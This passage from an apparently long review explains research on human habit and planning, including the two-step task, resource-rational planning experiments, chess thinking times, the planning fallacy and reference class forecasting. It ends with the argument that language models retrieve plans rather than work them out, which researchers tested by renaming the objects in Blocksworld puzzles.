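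The network's lack of goals seems the more serious difficulty. It adds milk because that step comes next, and nothing in it represents what the milk is for. A person who finds the carton empty can look for another or drink the coffee black. The thesis *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* reports two experiments showing that people adapt routines to changed circumstances quite readily, and that their choice of action depends on more than how often steps have occurred together. Ruh, Cooper and Mareschal (2009), in *A connectionist approach to modelling the flexible control of routine activities*, noted that earlier models either could not learn or had no connection to deliberate control, and proposed a recurrent network meant to learn and to connect to deliberate control.

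Both sides accept that people learn routines and can carry them out without comparing alternatives. They disagree about what people store in memory. If Botvinick and Plaut are right, a person can follow a routine reliably without storing a list of its steps, and recalls it by rebuilding it one step at a time.

### Counting habits

Slips show that routines run without supervision, but not how much of the day they fill. Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, had people report every hour what they were doing, thinking and feeling. They counted an action as a habit if the person did it almost every day and usually in the same setting. The figure usually quoted from this work is that 43% of actions were habits. People often thought about something else during habitual actions, and did so less often during other actions.

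In *How Habitual Is Everyday Life?*, Rebar and colleagues (2025) prompted 105 people in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week. They asked participants whether habit had led them to start what they were doing and, separately, whether they were doing it out of habit. On these measures, habit started about 65% of actions and guided the performance of 88%.

The two studies counted different things, so they do not show that people became more habitual between 2002 and 2025. Wood and colleagues relied on how often and where people did something, so a careful decision made daily in the same office could count as a habit. Rebar and colleagues relied on people's own impressions of how automatic their behaviour was, which may be inaccurate. The difference between starting an action and performing it also matters, since someone may deliberately decide to drive to a new town and then change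 gear entirely out of habit.

A habitual action can still follow a plan. In the 2025 study, 46% of actions were both started by habit and in line with what the person intended. People may have planned a routine carefully when they first adopted it and then stopped thinking about it.

### Past reward or a model of the task

Researchers designed the two-step task, introduced earlier, to separate habit from planning by looking at how people respond to wins and losses. The player first chooses between two options, A and B. Each usually leads to its own second pair of options but sometimes leads to the other's pair. The player then picks from the pair that comes up and may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly, so the player has to keep adjusting.

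Suppose A usually leads to pair X and B to pair Y. The player chooses A, lands on pair Y, which A rarely leads to, and wins. A player guided only by past reward will choose A again, because that choice won. A player who uses a model of the task will choose B, because B is more likely to lead back to pair Y. Computer scientists call the first kind of learning model-free and the second model-based.

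| A led to | Result | Model-free player's next choice | Model-based player's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair X (usual) | Win | A | A |
| Pair X (usual) | No win | B | B |
| Pair Y (rare) | Win | A | B |
| Pair Y (rare) | No win | B | A |

The table shows what each player would tend to do. Their tendencies differ only in rounds with a rare transition. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, the original experiment found that people use a mixture of both methods. Model-based choice requires more computation but can handle situations that are new to the person, while model-free choice is quick but depends on past experience. Researchers often treat the two as laboratory versions of planning and habit.

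Kuperwajs and colleagues describe two objections to this reading. Some researchers argue that a more sophisticated model-free learner could make choices that look model-based. For example, a player might learn over many rounds that B tends to win after a win on pair Y, and follow that rule without thinking about where B leads. Others argue that choices that look model-free may come from planning with a mistaken idea of the task. A player who wrongly believes that the first choice itself affects the chance of winning will repeat A after any win, however carefully they think ahead.

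So a player's choices alone can't show how much of the mixture is planning. The comparison with everyday habit is also loose, because a habit like putting on gardening boots comes from repeating an action in the same place, whereas the model-free player repeats whatever actions were recently rewarded.

Habit is also hard to identify because people may plan in advance. Experiments that Kuperwajs and colleagues review suggest that people simulate possible outcomes when they choose, when they receive a reward and while they rest between rounds. Thinking done before a choice could then let someone choose quickly without further thought, which would look like habit to an observer.

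## How do people decide how much to plan?

People plan more when further thought is likely to improve the result, and less when thinking is slow or takes more effort. In simple experiments they come fairly close to the best possible balance, but they depart from it in consistent ways. This research is based on resource rationality, the view that people make the best use of limited time and mental capacity. Deciding how much to think, and about what, is called metareasoning. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) traces the theory of metareasoning to artificial intelligence, where it began as a way for programs with limited computing power to decide which calculations to make.

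### What one more step of thought is worth

Suppose a driver can take route A, which is worth 5, or route B, which is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. B is worth 5 on average, so the driver has no reason to prefer either route. If the driver can check B before choosing, half the time B turns out to be worth 10 and the driver takes it, and the other half it is worth 0 and the driver takes A. The average result is (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5, so checking adds 2.5. Checking is worthwhile if it takes time and effort worth 1, but if it takes time and effort worth 3, the driver should just pick a route.

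Checking B helps only if it might change the driver's choice, so its value depends on A as well.

| Value of A | Best result without checking | Average result after checking B | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 (take B) | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5 (take B) | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 (either) | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 (take A) | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 9 (take A) | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 12 (take A) | 12 | 0 |

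If checking lowers the driver's payoff by 1, it is still worthwhile in the rows where A is worth 3, 5 or 7. When A is worth 12, nothing the driver could learn about B would change the choice.

Real planning takes more than one check, and sometimes the only reason to make a check is that it may make another one worthwhile. Suppose A is now worth 6 and B has two stretches of road, each worth +5 or −5 with equal chance. Checking only one stretch would be pointless, because even good news would raise B's average to just 5, which is still less than A. But a driver who checks the first stretch, and the second only after good news, will find that B is worth 10 a quarter of the time and otherwise takes A. This raises the average result from 6 to 7. If each check takes 0.5 off the result, checking takes off 0.75 on average, so the driver still comes out ahead by 0.25.

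### Planning as a series of costly decisions

Frederick Callaway and colleagues (2022) built a formal model on this reasoning, in which planning is itself a sequence of decisions. At each point the planner knows the value of some future situations and not others. The planner can either examine one more situation or stop thinking and act. Examining a situation always costs the same amount, written λ. On stopping, the planner takes the route that looks best, adding up the values found so far and using the average for anything not yet examined. The optimal strategy is the one that gives the highest average for

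value of the chosen route − λ × number of situations examined

A planning strategy determines which situation to examine next and when to stop, based on what the planner has found so far. Callaway and colleagues calculated the optimal strategy for small problems, then compared people's planning with it and with 48 simpler strategies. The simpler strategies combined three orders of search with four rules for cutting search short. The rules were to accept any route above a set value, to stop when one route is far enough ahead, to drop routes that look bad, and to look only a fixed number of steps ahead.

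The experiment used mouse clicks to track planning, which can't be observed directly. Participants moved a cartoon spider through a web in three steps and gained or lost 5 or 10 points at each stop. All 16 values were hidden at first. Participants could click on a stop to see its value, but only if it was next to the start or to a stop they had already revealed. They had to wait three seconds after each click, so looking ahead took time. They could stop clicking and move the spider whenever they liked.

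The 95 participants earned 0.92 points less per round than the most they could have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than somebody clicking at random. They explored the route that looked best so far on 81.5% of clicks, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. The optimal strategy does so on 75% to 100% of clicks, depending on the cost.

Participants also decided when to stop planning in roughly the way the optimal strategy does. They were more likely to stop when they had found a good route, as Simon's satisficing suggests, and more likely still when that route was much better than the next best. But the size of this difference affected them much less than it affects the optimal strategy. When Callaway and colleagues fitted the models to each person separately, the optimal strategy fitted 45 people best, exploring the best-looking route first fitted 41, and some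 other strategy fitted the remaining nine.

### Changing the plan to suit the problem

The first experiment's good fit could be a coincidence if people always explore the most promising route first and this happened to be the right strategy. A second experiment, with 298 people, used webs with four separate routes of five steps each. The large gains and losses were all on the first step in one version, could be on any step in another, and were all on the last step in the third. In the third version, most stops were worth plus or minus 1 point, but the end of each route was worth either +20 or −40.

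Participants compared the starts of all the routes when the first steps mattered most, but followed one route to its end, continuing past small losses, when the last steps mattered most. In the six-box game, by contrast, people tended to stop looking ahead when they came to a large loss, even when stopping cost them money. The two findings are compatible because the participants who continued past losses faced only small ones and had been told where the large amounts were.

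A third experiment allowed people to click anywhere. When the largest amounts were at the end of the routes, people usually clicked there first and so planned backwards. When the amounts were the same size throughout, they preferred to work forwards from the start. Of the stops they clicked, 92.4% came directly after one they had already revealed, compared with 75.5% for the optimal strategy. This preference barely hurt their performance, but the model does not explain it.

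People also preferred to plan forward in a fourth experiment, where they planned a road trip and typed in city names to see hotel prices. Only 7.2% of their searches broke the forward order, and they broke it more often when that was more useful. Callaway and colleagues think people find it easier to imagine what an action leads to than to work out which action would lead to a given outcome.

These experiments made planning easier by keeping values on the screen once people had revealed them. People solving the Tower of Hanoi lose track of goals they have set aside, but the spider's web task doesn't test that kind of memory. Participants also practised with quick feedback and knew the range of possible values. The results show that people can allocate their thinking sensibly under these conditions, but not that they do so when planning a career or a house move.

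### Looking ahead and then relying on habit

A planner who stops looking ahead still needs some idea of what lies beyond that point. In Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, the proposal is that people fill the gap with habit. They look a few steps ahead and then use how well things have usually gone from the point they have reached. This is called plan-until-habit, and it gives each option a value of

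gains and losses over the steps considered + usual value of the situation reached

For example, a driver might think that turning left saves 2 minutes and leads to a junction from which the rest of the trip usually saves another 6. Turning right saves 4 minutes but leads to a junction from which the rest usually saves only 3. The driver can choose left, which saves 8 minutes in total instead of 7, without picturing the roads beyond either junction. If those roads have changed since the last trip, the usual savings will be wrong, and the driver would have to look further ahead to find out.

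In this account, habit and planning are two ends of a scale. Someone who looks no steps ahead acts entirely on past experience, and someone who looks all the way to the end does not use it at all. The two-step task is too short to show much of the range between them, so Keramati and colleagues used a three-step task. Participants' choices fitted the plan-until-habit strategy, and participants looked fewer steps ahead when they had less time. In four-in-a-row, estimated planning depth also fell when players had less time per move.

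The idea also suggests when to look further. Kuperwajs and colleagues explain that, in later versions, the planner extends a line of thought if new information could change the choice and add enough value, as in the example of the two routes. Checking this takes little computation because the planner already has a rough value for every line. They add that the scheme can explain why larger rewards draw people's attention to certain options, and why people rely more on habit as they gain practice.

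### Leaving things out

People can also save effort by simplifying the problem before they start searching. The girl who solved VanLehn's river puzzle did this when she ignored the current. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked whether people leave out the right things. They described a simplified version of a problem as a choice of which details to include, and gave it a value:

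value of a simplification = result of using the plan it produces − number of details included

People plan using a simplified version of the problem, but the plan's result depends on the real problem. Someone who forgets about the sofa in the living room can plan a route that would work if the room were empty and then walk into the sofa.

Ho and colleagues tested this with mazes on a screen. Their model subtracted 1 point for each step and 1 point for each obstacle the planner kept in mind, so keeping an obstacle in mind was worthwhile if it saved more than one step. In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. People were more aware of the obstacles that, according to the model, they should consider.

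To test whether people just remember whatever they passed on the way, Ho and colleagues designed mazes where some obstacles were far from the best route but important in choosing it. People tended to remember these obstacles too. Ho and colleagues then had one new group look at the same patterns for the same length of time without planning, and another follow a trail of markers along a route that an earlier participant had taken. The model still helped explain what the planners remembered after they accounted for what both groups remembered.

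In another version, people had to move the mouse over each hidden obstacle to see it, and they mostly looked at the ones the model would include. Ho and colleagues also compared their model with ten other explanations, including the idea that people notice obstacles as a by-product of ordinary search. Across nine measures, leaving out their model worsened the fit the most or second most of all the explanations.

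This is good evidence about what people end up paying attention to, but the model doesn't explain how they choose it. With seven obstacles there are 2⁷ = 128 possible simplifications, and the computer found the best one by solving the maze with each. A person who did that would do far more work than somebody who considered all seven obstacles at once. Ho and colleagues say their calculation isn't meant to describe the steps people go through, and they leave open how people find a good simplification with so little effort.

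### Thinking time in chess

Russek and colleagues looked outside the laboratory for the same trade-off between the benefits and drawbacks of planning, using 12.5 million games from the chess website Lichess. Each player has a clock and loses if it runs out, so spending more time on one move leaves less for later ones.

For every position, Russek and colleagues used the chess program Stockfish to find the move that looked best at a glance and the best move after a deep search. They measured the benefit of thinking as the difference between the two moves' chances of winning. In one of their examples, taking a pawn with the queen looks good for Black at first, but a deeper search shows that it lets White sacrifice a rook and force checkmate. Black should offer to exchange queens instead. In another, the obvious move is also the best one, so further thought gains nothing.

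Players thought longer when the benefit was larger, in all 11 time limits studied. As the benefit rose from 0 to 40 percentage points in the chance of winning, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. The link was modestly stronger among better players.

Players can't know how much thinking will help until they have done it, so Russek and colleagues also estimated the benefit a player might expect, given how uncertain the value of each move was. This estimate predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. It also explained why players spend time on positions where the obvious move turns out to be right, because they couldn't be sure of it at the start.

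Most studies assume how much people lose by taking time to think, but Russek and colleagues could measure it. They compared how often players won from equally good positions with different amounts of time left. Using up time hurt a player's chances only a little when plenty was left, but a great deal when time was short. From these figures alone, they worked out that thinking time should rise with the benefit of thinking, but by less and less, and should be longer in games with longer time limits. Players' actual thinking times followed both patterns.

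According to the calculation, players should speed up steadily as the clock runs down, but people moved slowest in the middle of the game and faster at either end. Russek and colleagues suggest that people open quickly because they have prepared their first moves, whereas Stockfish has no prepared openings. Players may also slow down because a position looks complicated. That rule would often lead them to think when it was useful, without weighing the benefit of thinking against the time it takes, and Russek and colleagues don't claim that players weigh these consciously. They also acknowledge that some earlier studies of simpler decisions cast doubt on whether people balance time against accuracy this well.

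### When looking at the goal takes time

Nobody controls how much effort thinking takes in chess, but an experiment can vary that effort while keeping the puzzle the same. In *Paying the price works*, Morgan and Patrick gave 36 students who had never seen the Tower of Hanoi a series of four-disk problems, each needing at least 15 moves. Every student could always see the current position. One group could also see the target position all the time. A second group had to move the mouse over the target position to see it, and a third had to do that and then wait 2.5 seconds.

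| | Target always visible | Mouse movement | Mouse movement and wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the target per problem | Not recorded | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Seconds before the first move, not counting time spent getting to the target | 7.7 | 9.1 | 11.2 |
| Moves per problem | 22.7 | 21.7 | 18.2 |
| Problems solved in 15 moves | 13% | 22% | 50% |
| Total seconds per problem | 53.3 | 55.7 | 49.5 |

Students who had to wait memorised the target, thought for longer before they started and made fewer moves. They were the only group that clearly improved during the session. In a second experiment with 54 students, a ten-second interruption did less harm to those who had to wait. They resumed without looking at the target again in 6.3 of 9 interrupted problems, compared with 1.9 for students who only had to move the mouse.

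The students adapted to how hard it was to see the target, as resource rationality predicts. But students who could always see it were also free to memorise it, and if they had, they would probably have made fewer moves without taking any longer overall. Nobody told them to use as few moves as possible, and they may have preferred a slower method that took less effort. Wayne Gray and colleagues, whose theory of soft constraints inspired the experiment, propose instead that people choose whatever saves time over the next few seconds, even if it doesn't save time on the whole task. Glancing at a visible target is quicker than memorising it, so they keep glancing.

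Planning more doesn't always help. *The influence of goal-state access cost on planning during problem solving* (Waldron, Patrick and Duggan, 2011) used the same 2.5-second wait with puzzles about sliding coloured blocks. People again planned more before moving, but Morgan and Patrick report that they needed just as many moves. A grid of blocks is harder to remember than a target with four disks, so it may take up memory that people need for planning. It is also unclear why the wait works. Erik Altmann suggested to Morgan and Patrick that people may simply use the delay to think, rather than trying to avoid it.

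### Can a freely chosen cost explain anything?

A serious objection to resource rationality is that nobody can see how much effort a step of thought takes another person, so researchers can assume whatever amount makes the behaviour rational. If the driver in the first example checks route B, a researcher can say that the effort of checking must have been below 2.5. If the driver doesn't check, it must have been above 2.5. Either way the driver counts as rational, and the theory has explained nothing. The same can happen with a whole strategy. When people prefer to plan forwards for no apparent reason, a researcher can propose that planning backwards takes some hidden effort, which makes their preference optimal.

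The theory can be tested because a cost chosen to fit some choices must also predict others. A driver who checks B when A is worth 5 but not when A is worth 3 has a cost of checking between 1.5 and 2.5, and so shouldn't check when A is worth 9. If the driver does check, that is evidence against the theory. Callaway and colleagues tested their model this way. They set each person's cost using four-fifths of the data, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every fifth. Although the optimal model had one main adjustable number and the simpler strategies had three to nine, it predicted people's behavior better than any combination of those strategies in seven of the eight settings.

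The model predicts that people who find clicking more burdensome will click less and also stick more closely to the route that looks best. People who clicked less did stick to it more closely, with a correlation of −0.48, or −0.35 after accounting for every route looking equally good on the first click.

Other studies left less room to adjust the model to fit the data. Ho and colleagues registered their predictions before collecting data and used the same penalty for every obstacle. Russek and colleagues estimated the value of time from the results of games rather than from how long players thought, although they had to choose one number to convert the computer's search time into human thinking time.

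This reply works where researchers fix the costs in advance or test them on new choices, but not for explanations added afterwards. Callaway and colleagues' model needed an extra preference for planning forwards to do best on the road trip task. Without it, a simple strategy of checking the nearest cities first predicted people's behavior better than the model did. The preference had already appeared in the spider's web task, so it wasn't introduced just to fit the road trip results, but nobody has measured the cost that is supposed to explain it.

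Predicting people's planning doesn't explain how they manage to plan so well. The spider's web has eight possible routes but over four billion possible combinations of revealed and hidden values, and the optimal strategy specifies what to do in each. People clearly don't work through all of these before they click. Callaway and colleagues tested the idea that people consider only whether one more click would help if they had to choose a route straight afterwards, but this predicted behaviour poorly. Callaway and colleagues think people may learn good strategies from experience, but say that researchers don't yet understand how people could learn them so quickly.

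## Why do people expect to finish sooner than they do?

People may learn from experience how to plan, but they learn much less about how long their plans will take. They expect to finish sooner than they do mainly because they picture how the task ahead will go and give little thought to how long similar tasks took. The planning fallacy is psychologists' term for expecting one's own task to take less time than it will, even though similar tasks took longer. Some researchers think people also underestimate because they remember past tasks as shorter than they were.

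### The inside view and the outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977, published in 1979). They observed that scientists and writers are notorious for underestimating how long a project will take, even after falling behind schedule many times before. Wishful thinking can explain some of this, but Kahneman and Tversky noted that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it.

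They distinguished two kinds of information that a forecaster can use. Singular information concerns the case at hand, and distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out. For someone predicting the sales of a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales of other novels are distributional. A planner can take what they called the internal approach and think through the details of the project, or take the external approach and ask how long such projects usually take. Many writers now call these the inside view and the outside view.

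The inside view leads to underestimates because planners expect no delays when each one is unlikely. Small risks add up, though. A building will be ready on time only if the materials arrive, nobody goes on strike and the weather is normal. If ten separate things could delay it, each with a 10% chance, the chance of no delay is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The building will therefore be late in nearly two cases out of three. Kahneman and Tversky add that allowing some extra time for delays rarely solves the problem, because people start from their original estimate and adjust it too little.

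A planner who takes the outside view doesn't need to foresee what will go wrong, because the results of past projects already include the effects of problems such as strikes and storms. But according to Kahneman and Tversky, people who know a project in detail or are deeply involved in it tend to see it as unique, which makes it hard to treat it as one of a group. They suggest that rewording the question can help. An expert asked what a new product will cost to develop will probably add up the costs of its parts, but an expert asked by what percentage it will exceed its budget is more likely to think of how far other products exceeded theirs.

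### Students and their deadlines

Kahneman and Tversky offered an explanation but few measurements. Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested it in five studies with university students, reported in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). In the first, they telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis. Each student gave three dates for handing it in: their best estimate, the date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and the date if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived.

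| Prediction | Predicted days | Actual days | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 55.5 | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 | 55.5 | 49% |

Fewer than half the students finished even by the date they had given for the worst case. The true average delay was longer than the table shows, because the table leaves out four students who hadn't finished two semesters later. The predictions still correlated 0.77 with the actual dates, so students who expected to take longer generally did.

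A thesis is an unusual task, so Buehler and colleagues asked 104 other students to name one piece of schoolwork and one other task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they meant to finish in the next week. The schoolwork took 10.7 days on average instead of the predicted 5.8, and the other tasks took 9.2 days instead of 5.0. Students were on average 74% certain that they would finish their schoolwork on time, but only 37% did. Telling half of them in advance that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference, so they were probably not just trying to make a good impression. The students reported their own finishing times, so these figures are less reliable than the thesis dates.

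Deadlines influenced what students did more than what they expected to do. Among the 62 students whose schoolwork had a deadline, the work was due in 12.9 days on average. They expected to finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0. Deadlines correlated 0.82 with finishing times and 0.23 with predictions. In the next study, students wrote down the deadline before making a prediction. Their predictions followed the deadline closely, and they finished only about a day late on average.

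### Building a scenario

In that study, Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. They could understand 67 of the recordings. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans for the project and how it would probably go. One student said, "I'll start it Tuesday, get as much done as I can", and expected to finish the rest on Wednesday. Only 3% of thoughts were about things that might go wrong, and 7% were about past experience, nearly all of it with projects that had gone well.

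When asked afterwards, most of the students could describe a project they had finished later than expected. Independent judges rated the causes the students gave for these delays as more temporary and more specific to the occasion than the causes they gave for a friend's delay. Someone who blames a late essay on a visit from relatives has no reason to expect the next one to be late, unless relatives are due to visit again.

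Fire officers and chess masters often recognise a situation and recall what to do. These students instead worked out steps to suit a particular week, with its classes, free mornings and borrowed computers, and imagined carrying them out. They also disregarded remembered cases that could have warned them of delays. So people do not always plan by retrieving an old plan, as in case-based planning, and sometimes they would do better to use their memories more. The students' scenarios still drew on memory, since a student needs to know how essays get written to divide the work on one between Tuesday and Wednesday. Imagining a scenario is also a very limited kind of search, because the students considered only one course of events, in which nearly everything went well.

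People don't say aloud everything that influences their thinking. Students seldom mentioned their deadlines, although their predictions closely followed those deadlines. Memories could also have influenced the predictions without being mentioned. Buehler and colleagues found that students who mentioned the past were no more accurate than the rest, but too few mentioned it for the comparison to be informative.

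### Connecting past and present

Buehler and colleagues tested whether drawing on past experience makes people's predictions more realistic. They gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour. Half had one week to complete it and half had two, and the computer recorded when they finished. Each student predicted when they would finish under one of three conditions.

- The control group predicted without any reminder of the past.
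- The recall group first reported how long before a deadline they had usually finished similar work, and the instructions told them to keep this in mind.
- The linking group did the same, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they kept to their usual pattern. They also described a believable series of events, based on their experience, that would lead them to finish then.

| | Control | Recall | Linking |
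|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |
| Average error in days, early or late | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Remembering the past was not enough to make students less optimistic. The linking group's predictions were right on average because more students overestimated how long they would take, which balanced those who underestimated it. But individual predictions were no more accurate.

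It is also unclear whether memory produced the change. Students' usual finishing times did not correlate significantly with their predictions in any group, so students in the linking group did not simply apply their past record. They may have become more cautious because they had imagined slower progress. Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that to rule this out they would have needed another group that imagined slow progress without recalling anything.

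Students' predictions would have been worse if they had relied on their memories of similar work. They remembered finishing such work a little over a day before the deadline, but on average they finished the tutorial several days before it. Predicting from past cases, known as the outside view, helps only if people remember those cases accurately and the new task resembles them.

People are less optimistic about when others will finish. In the last study, 123 more students each predicted when somebody from the control group would finish the tutorial. On average, they expected it to take 8.5 days. The people doing it had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. Nearly half of these observers mentioned the other person's past record, while only 2% of the control group had mentioned their own. But observers who saw only the other person's plans, without the record, still predicted 8.0 days. More than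 half of them mentioned possible problems, compared with about 10% of the people making the plans. Observers therefore seem to predict later dates mostly because they judge a plan as outsiders and look for its weaknesses.

### Do people remember tasks as shorter than they were?

In Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, people have useful memories and ignore them. Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed in 2005 that people do consult their memories, but remember tasks as taking less time than they did. In that case, telling people to think harder about the past would not help.

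The two explanations differ most clearly on unfamiliar tasks. If people underestimate because they neglect the past, they should also underestimate a task they have never done. If they rely on memories that are too short, the error should appear only once they have some experience. An experiment with origami favoured the memory explanation. Students who had seen the instructions for folding three paper rabbits, but not yet tried it, typically predicted 20 minutes and took 11. Other students, who estimated the time after folding the rabbits, typically said 10 minutes when it had taken 13.5.

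In a larger experiment, 544 students folded one, three or nine rabbits, then either estimated how long this had taken or predicted how long three more would take. Among those who had folded three, the estimates and predictions were too low by similar amounts. Underestimation became more common with practice, but the average error of the predictions fell from 2.9 minutes after one rabbit to 1.4 after nine. Nothing could interrupt the students in the laboratory, so forgetting to allow for interruptions can't explain why they underestimated.

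People also overestimate how long some familiar tasks take. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks lasting 1 to 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate tasks shorter than two minutes and underestimate longer ones, whether they were remembering or predicting the time. The pattern for remembered times has been known as Vierordt's law since the nineteenth century.

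Other research on memory for time gives partial support. *Prospective and retrospective duration judgments* (Block and Zakay, 1997) reviewed 20 experiments and found that people who knew beforehand that they would have to judge a duration gave longer and more consistent answers than people who were asked only afterwards. Outside the laboratory, people rarely time what they do, so their memories are mostly like those of people asked afterwards. But this comparison doesn't check either group's answers against a clock, so it doesn't show by itself that remembered durations are too short.

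Griffin and Buehler objected that the planning fallacy makes no prediction in many of the cases where the memory explanation seemed to do better. Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie (2005), in *The broad applicability of memory bias and its coexistence with the planning fallacy*, replied that underestimation almost certainly has several causes and that they had never claimed only one theory was right. But they maintained that neglecting the past can't fully explain underestimation if the neglected memories are themselves biased.

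Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between how long a task takes and when a person finishes it. The origami students estimated minutes of continuous work, while the thesis students predicted a date. A student can be right about the hours a thesis needs and still hand it in three weeks late because of other courses, illness or a slow start. Remembering past tasks as shorter than they were explains errors in estimated minutes well, but explains missed dates less well. The students with the computer tutorial remembered finishing past tasks closer to the deadline than they finished this one, so their memories should have made them pessimistic.

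### Optimism and deliberate understatement

People's predictions depend on their motives as well as their memory. Brunnermeier et al. (2008), in *The Planning Fallacy*, compared an economic theory of the error with psychologists' experiments. They report that people misjudge more when they have a reason to finish quickly and less when they have a reason to predict accurately.

On large projects, these motives can be strong. Buehler and colleagues recount that in 1957 planners expected the Sydney Opera House to open early in 1963 at a cost of $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. In 1969 the mayor of Montreal promised that the whole 1976 Olympics would cost $120 million. The stadium's retractable roof alone cost that much, and it was not in place until 1989.

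Buehler and colleagues give two explanations for such failures other than sincere optimism. Promoters may deliberately understate time and cost to win political approval, and new technology may turn out to be harder than anyone expected. Neither applies to a student writing an essay, so the student studies show that people can be sincerely too optimistic, but not how much of the error on an opera house is sincere. Bent Flyvbjerg, Massimo Garbuio and Dan Lovallo name both sincere error and deception in the title of a 2009 article that Buehler recommends, *Delusion and deception in large infrastructure projects*.

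Famous disasters are also a poor guide to how often projects overrun, because people remember them for being extreme. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a study of a large sample of public and private projects, many of which fell short despite better management tools.

The remedy depends on whether a low estimate is a mistake or deliberate. Planners who are mistaken may correct their estimates when they see how similar projects went. Promoters who understate the cost on purpose already know that the estimate is too low, and will change it only if they no longer benefit from understating it.

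### Forecasting from similar projects

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a procedure for combining the inside and outside views, in five steps.

1. Choose a group of similar cases, known as the reference class.
2. Find out, or estimate, how those cases turned out.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand.
4. Judge how well such intuitive estimates predict what happens.
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the average of the group, and move it further the less reliable such estimates are.

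A simple way to do the last step is

forecast = group average + reliability × (intuitive estimate − group average)

where reliability runs from 0 for estimates that are worthless to 1 for estimates that are always right. Suppose a student's essays take 12 days on average, but this one looks easy and the student expects it to take 6. With a reliability of 0.5, the forecast is 12 + 0.5 × (6 − 12) = 9 days. With a reliability of 0, it would be 12 days, however easy the essay looked.

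Forecasters now call this approach reference class forecasting. When Kahneman and Tversky proposed it, they said nobody had evaluated it systematically. Later experiments support its central idea, at least for short tasks. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) told people how long a task had really taken, which made their predictions more accurate in all three experiments. In one of them, they recruited people at places such as fast food restaurants and video arcades and told them how long others had taken on average. Measured times seem more useful than remembered ones, since the students in Buehler and colleagues' linking group, who relied on memory, became less optimistic but not more accurate.

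Forecasters can also apply the inside view more thoroughly by dividing the task into parts and estimating each one. In *Time Predictions*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment with two groups in which estimates built from parts were on average 0% and 8% too low, while estimates for whole tasks were 13% and 26% too low. In a study of software development, however, dividing the work made estimates higher but less accurate. The method depends on identifying all the parts, and a planner who hasn't thought of a possible strike will leave it out of the list.

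Choosing the reference class is the hardest part of forecasting from similar projects. Kahneman and Tversky's publisher could compare a new novel with the same author's other books, with books on the same subject or with hardcover novels in general. A narrow group is more relevant but may contain only a few cases, all unlike the new book in some way, while a broad group gives a more reliable average but may be of little use for predicting how this book will do.

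On large projects, clients can apply the idea by adding a standard percentage to every estimate. But a percentage worked out for one field may not suit another, and contractors who know the client will add, say, 30% could exploit it by submitting lower bids.

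## Why do critics say that language models retrieve plans?

Critics say that language models retrieve plans mainly because models that could solve a familiar puzzle often failed when researchers changed only the names in it. In 2023 and 2024, changing the names eliminated nearly all of ordinary language models' successes. In a more recent test, it reduced the strongest model's successes by about 6%, so the results no longer suggest that the best models just repeat remembered plans. These tests can't show whether a model fills in learned templates or uses general procedures.

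### Kambhampati's argument

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, explains why he thinks language models retrieve. His argument has five steps.

1. A language model answers by approximate retrieval, rebuilding likely text one word at a time. A database, by contrast, returns exactly what somebody stored in it.
2. The training text covers much of the web, so a correct answer to a well-known problem may come from similar text.
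3. Correct answers to familiar problems therefore can't show that the model worked anything out.
4. Researchers can make the remembered text less useful by changing the names of the objects and actions, which leaves the problem itself the same.
5. A model that works out its plans should do as well as before, and one that relies on remembered text should do worse.

Kambhampati notes that the same doubt arises with people. Asking a job candidate why manhole covers are round may once have shown how the candidate reasons, but now it mostly shows whether they have studied lists of interview questions.

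He also distinguishes knowing about actions from assembling them into a plan whose steps don't interfere with one another. He thinks language models are good at the first and bad at the second. A language model's wedding plan can look fine because nobody carries it out exactly as written. To test whether models can assemble a working plan, his group used puzzles in which a computer program can check every step.

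### Blocksworld and its disguises

Researchers have long tested planning programs on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks on a table. The player can hold only one block at a time. The usual English instructions, reproduced in *ARBOR* (2026), allow four actions: picking up a block from the table, putting down a block, stacking a block on another, and unstacking a block from another. The player can take a block, or stack something on it, only if nothing is on top of it.

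Suppose the red, blue and green blocks are on the table, and the goal is to have red on blue and blue on green. A player who puts red on blue first achieves half the goal but then has to undo it, because blue can't move with red on top. The player should put blue on green first.

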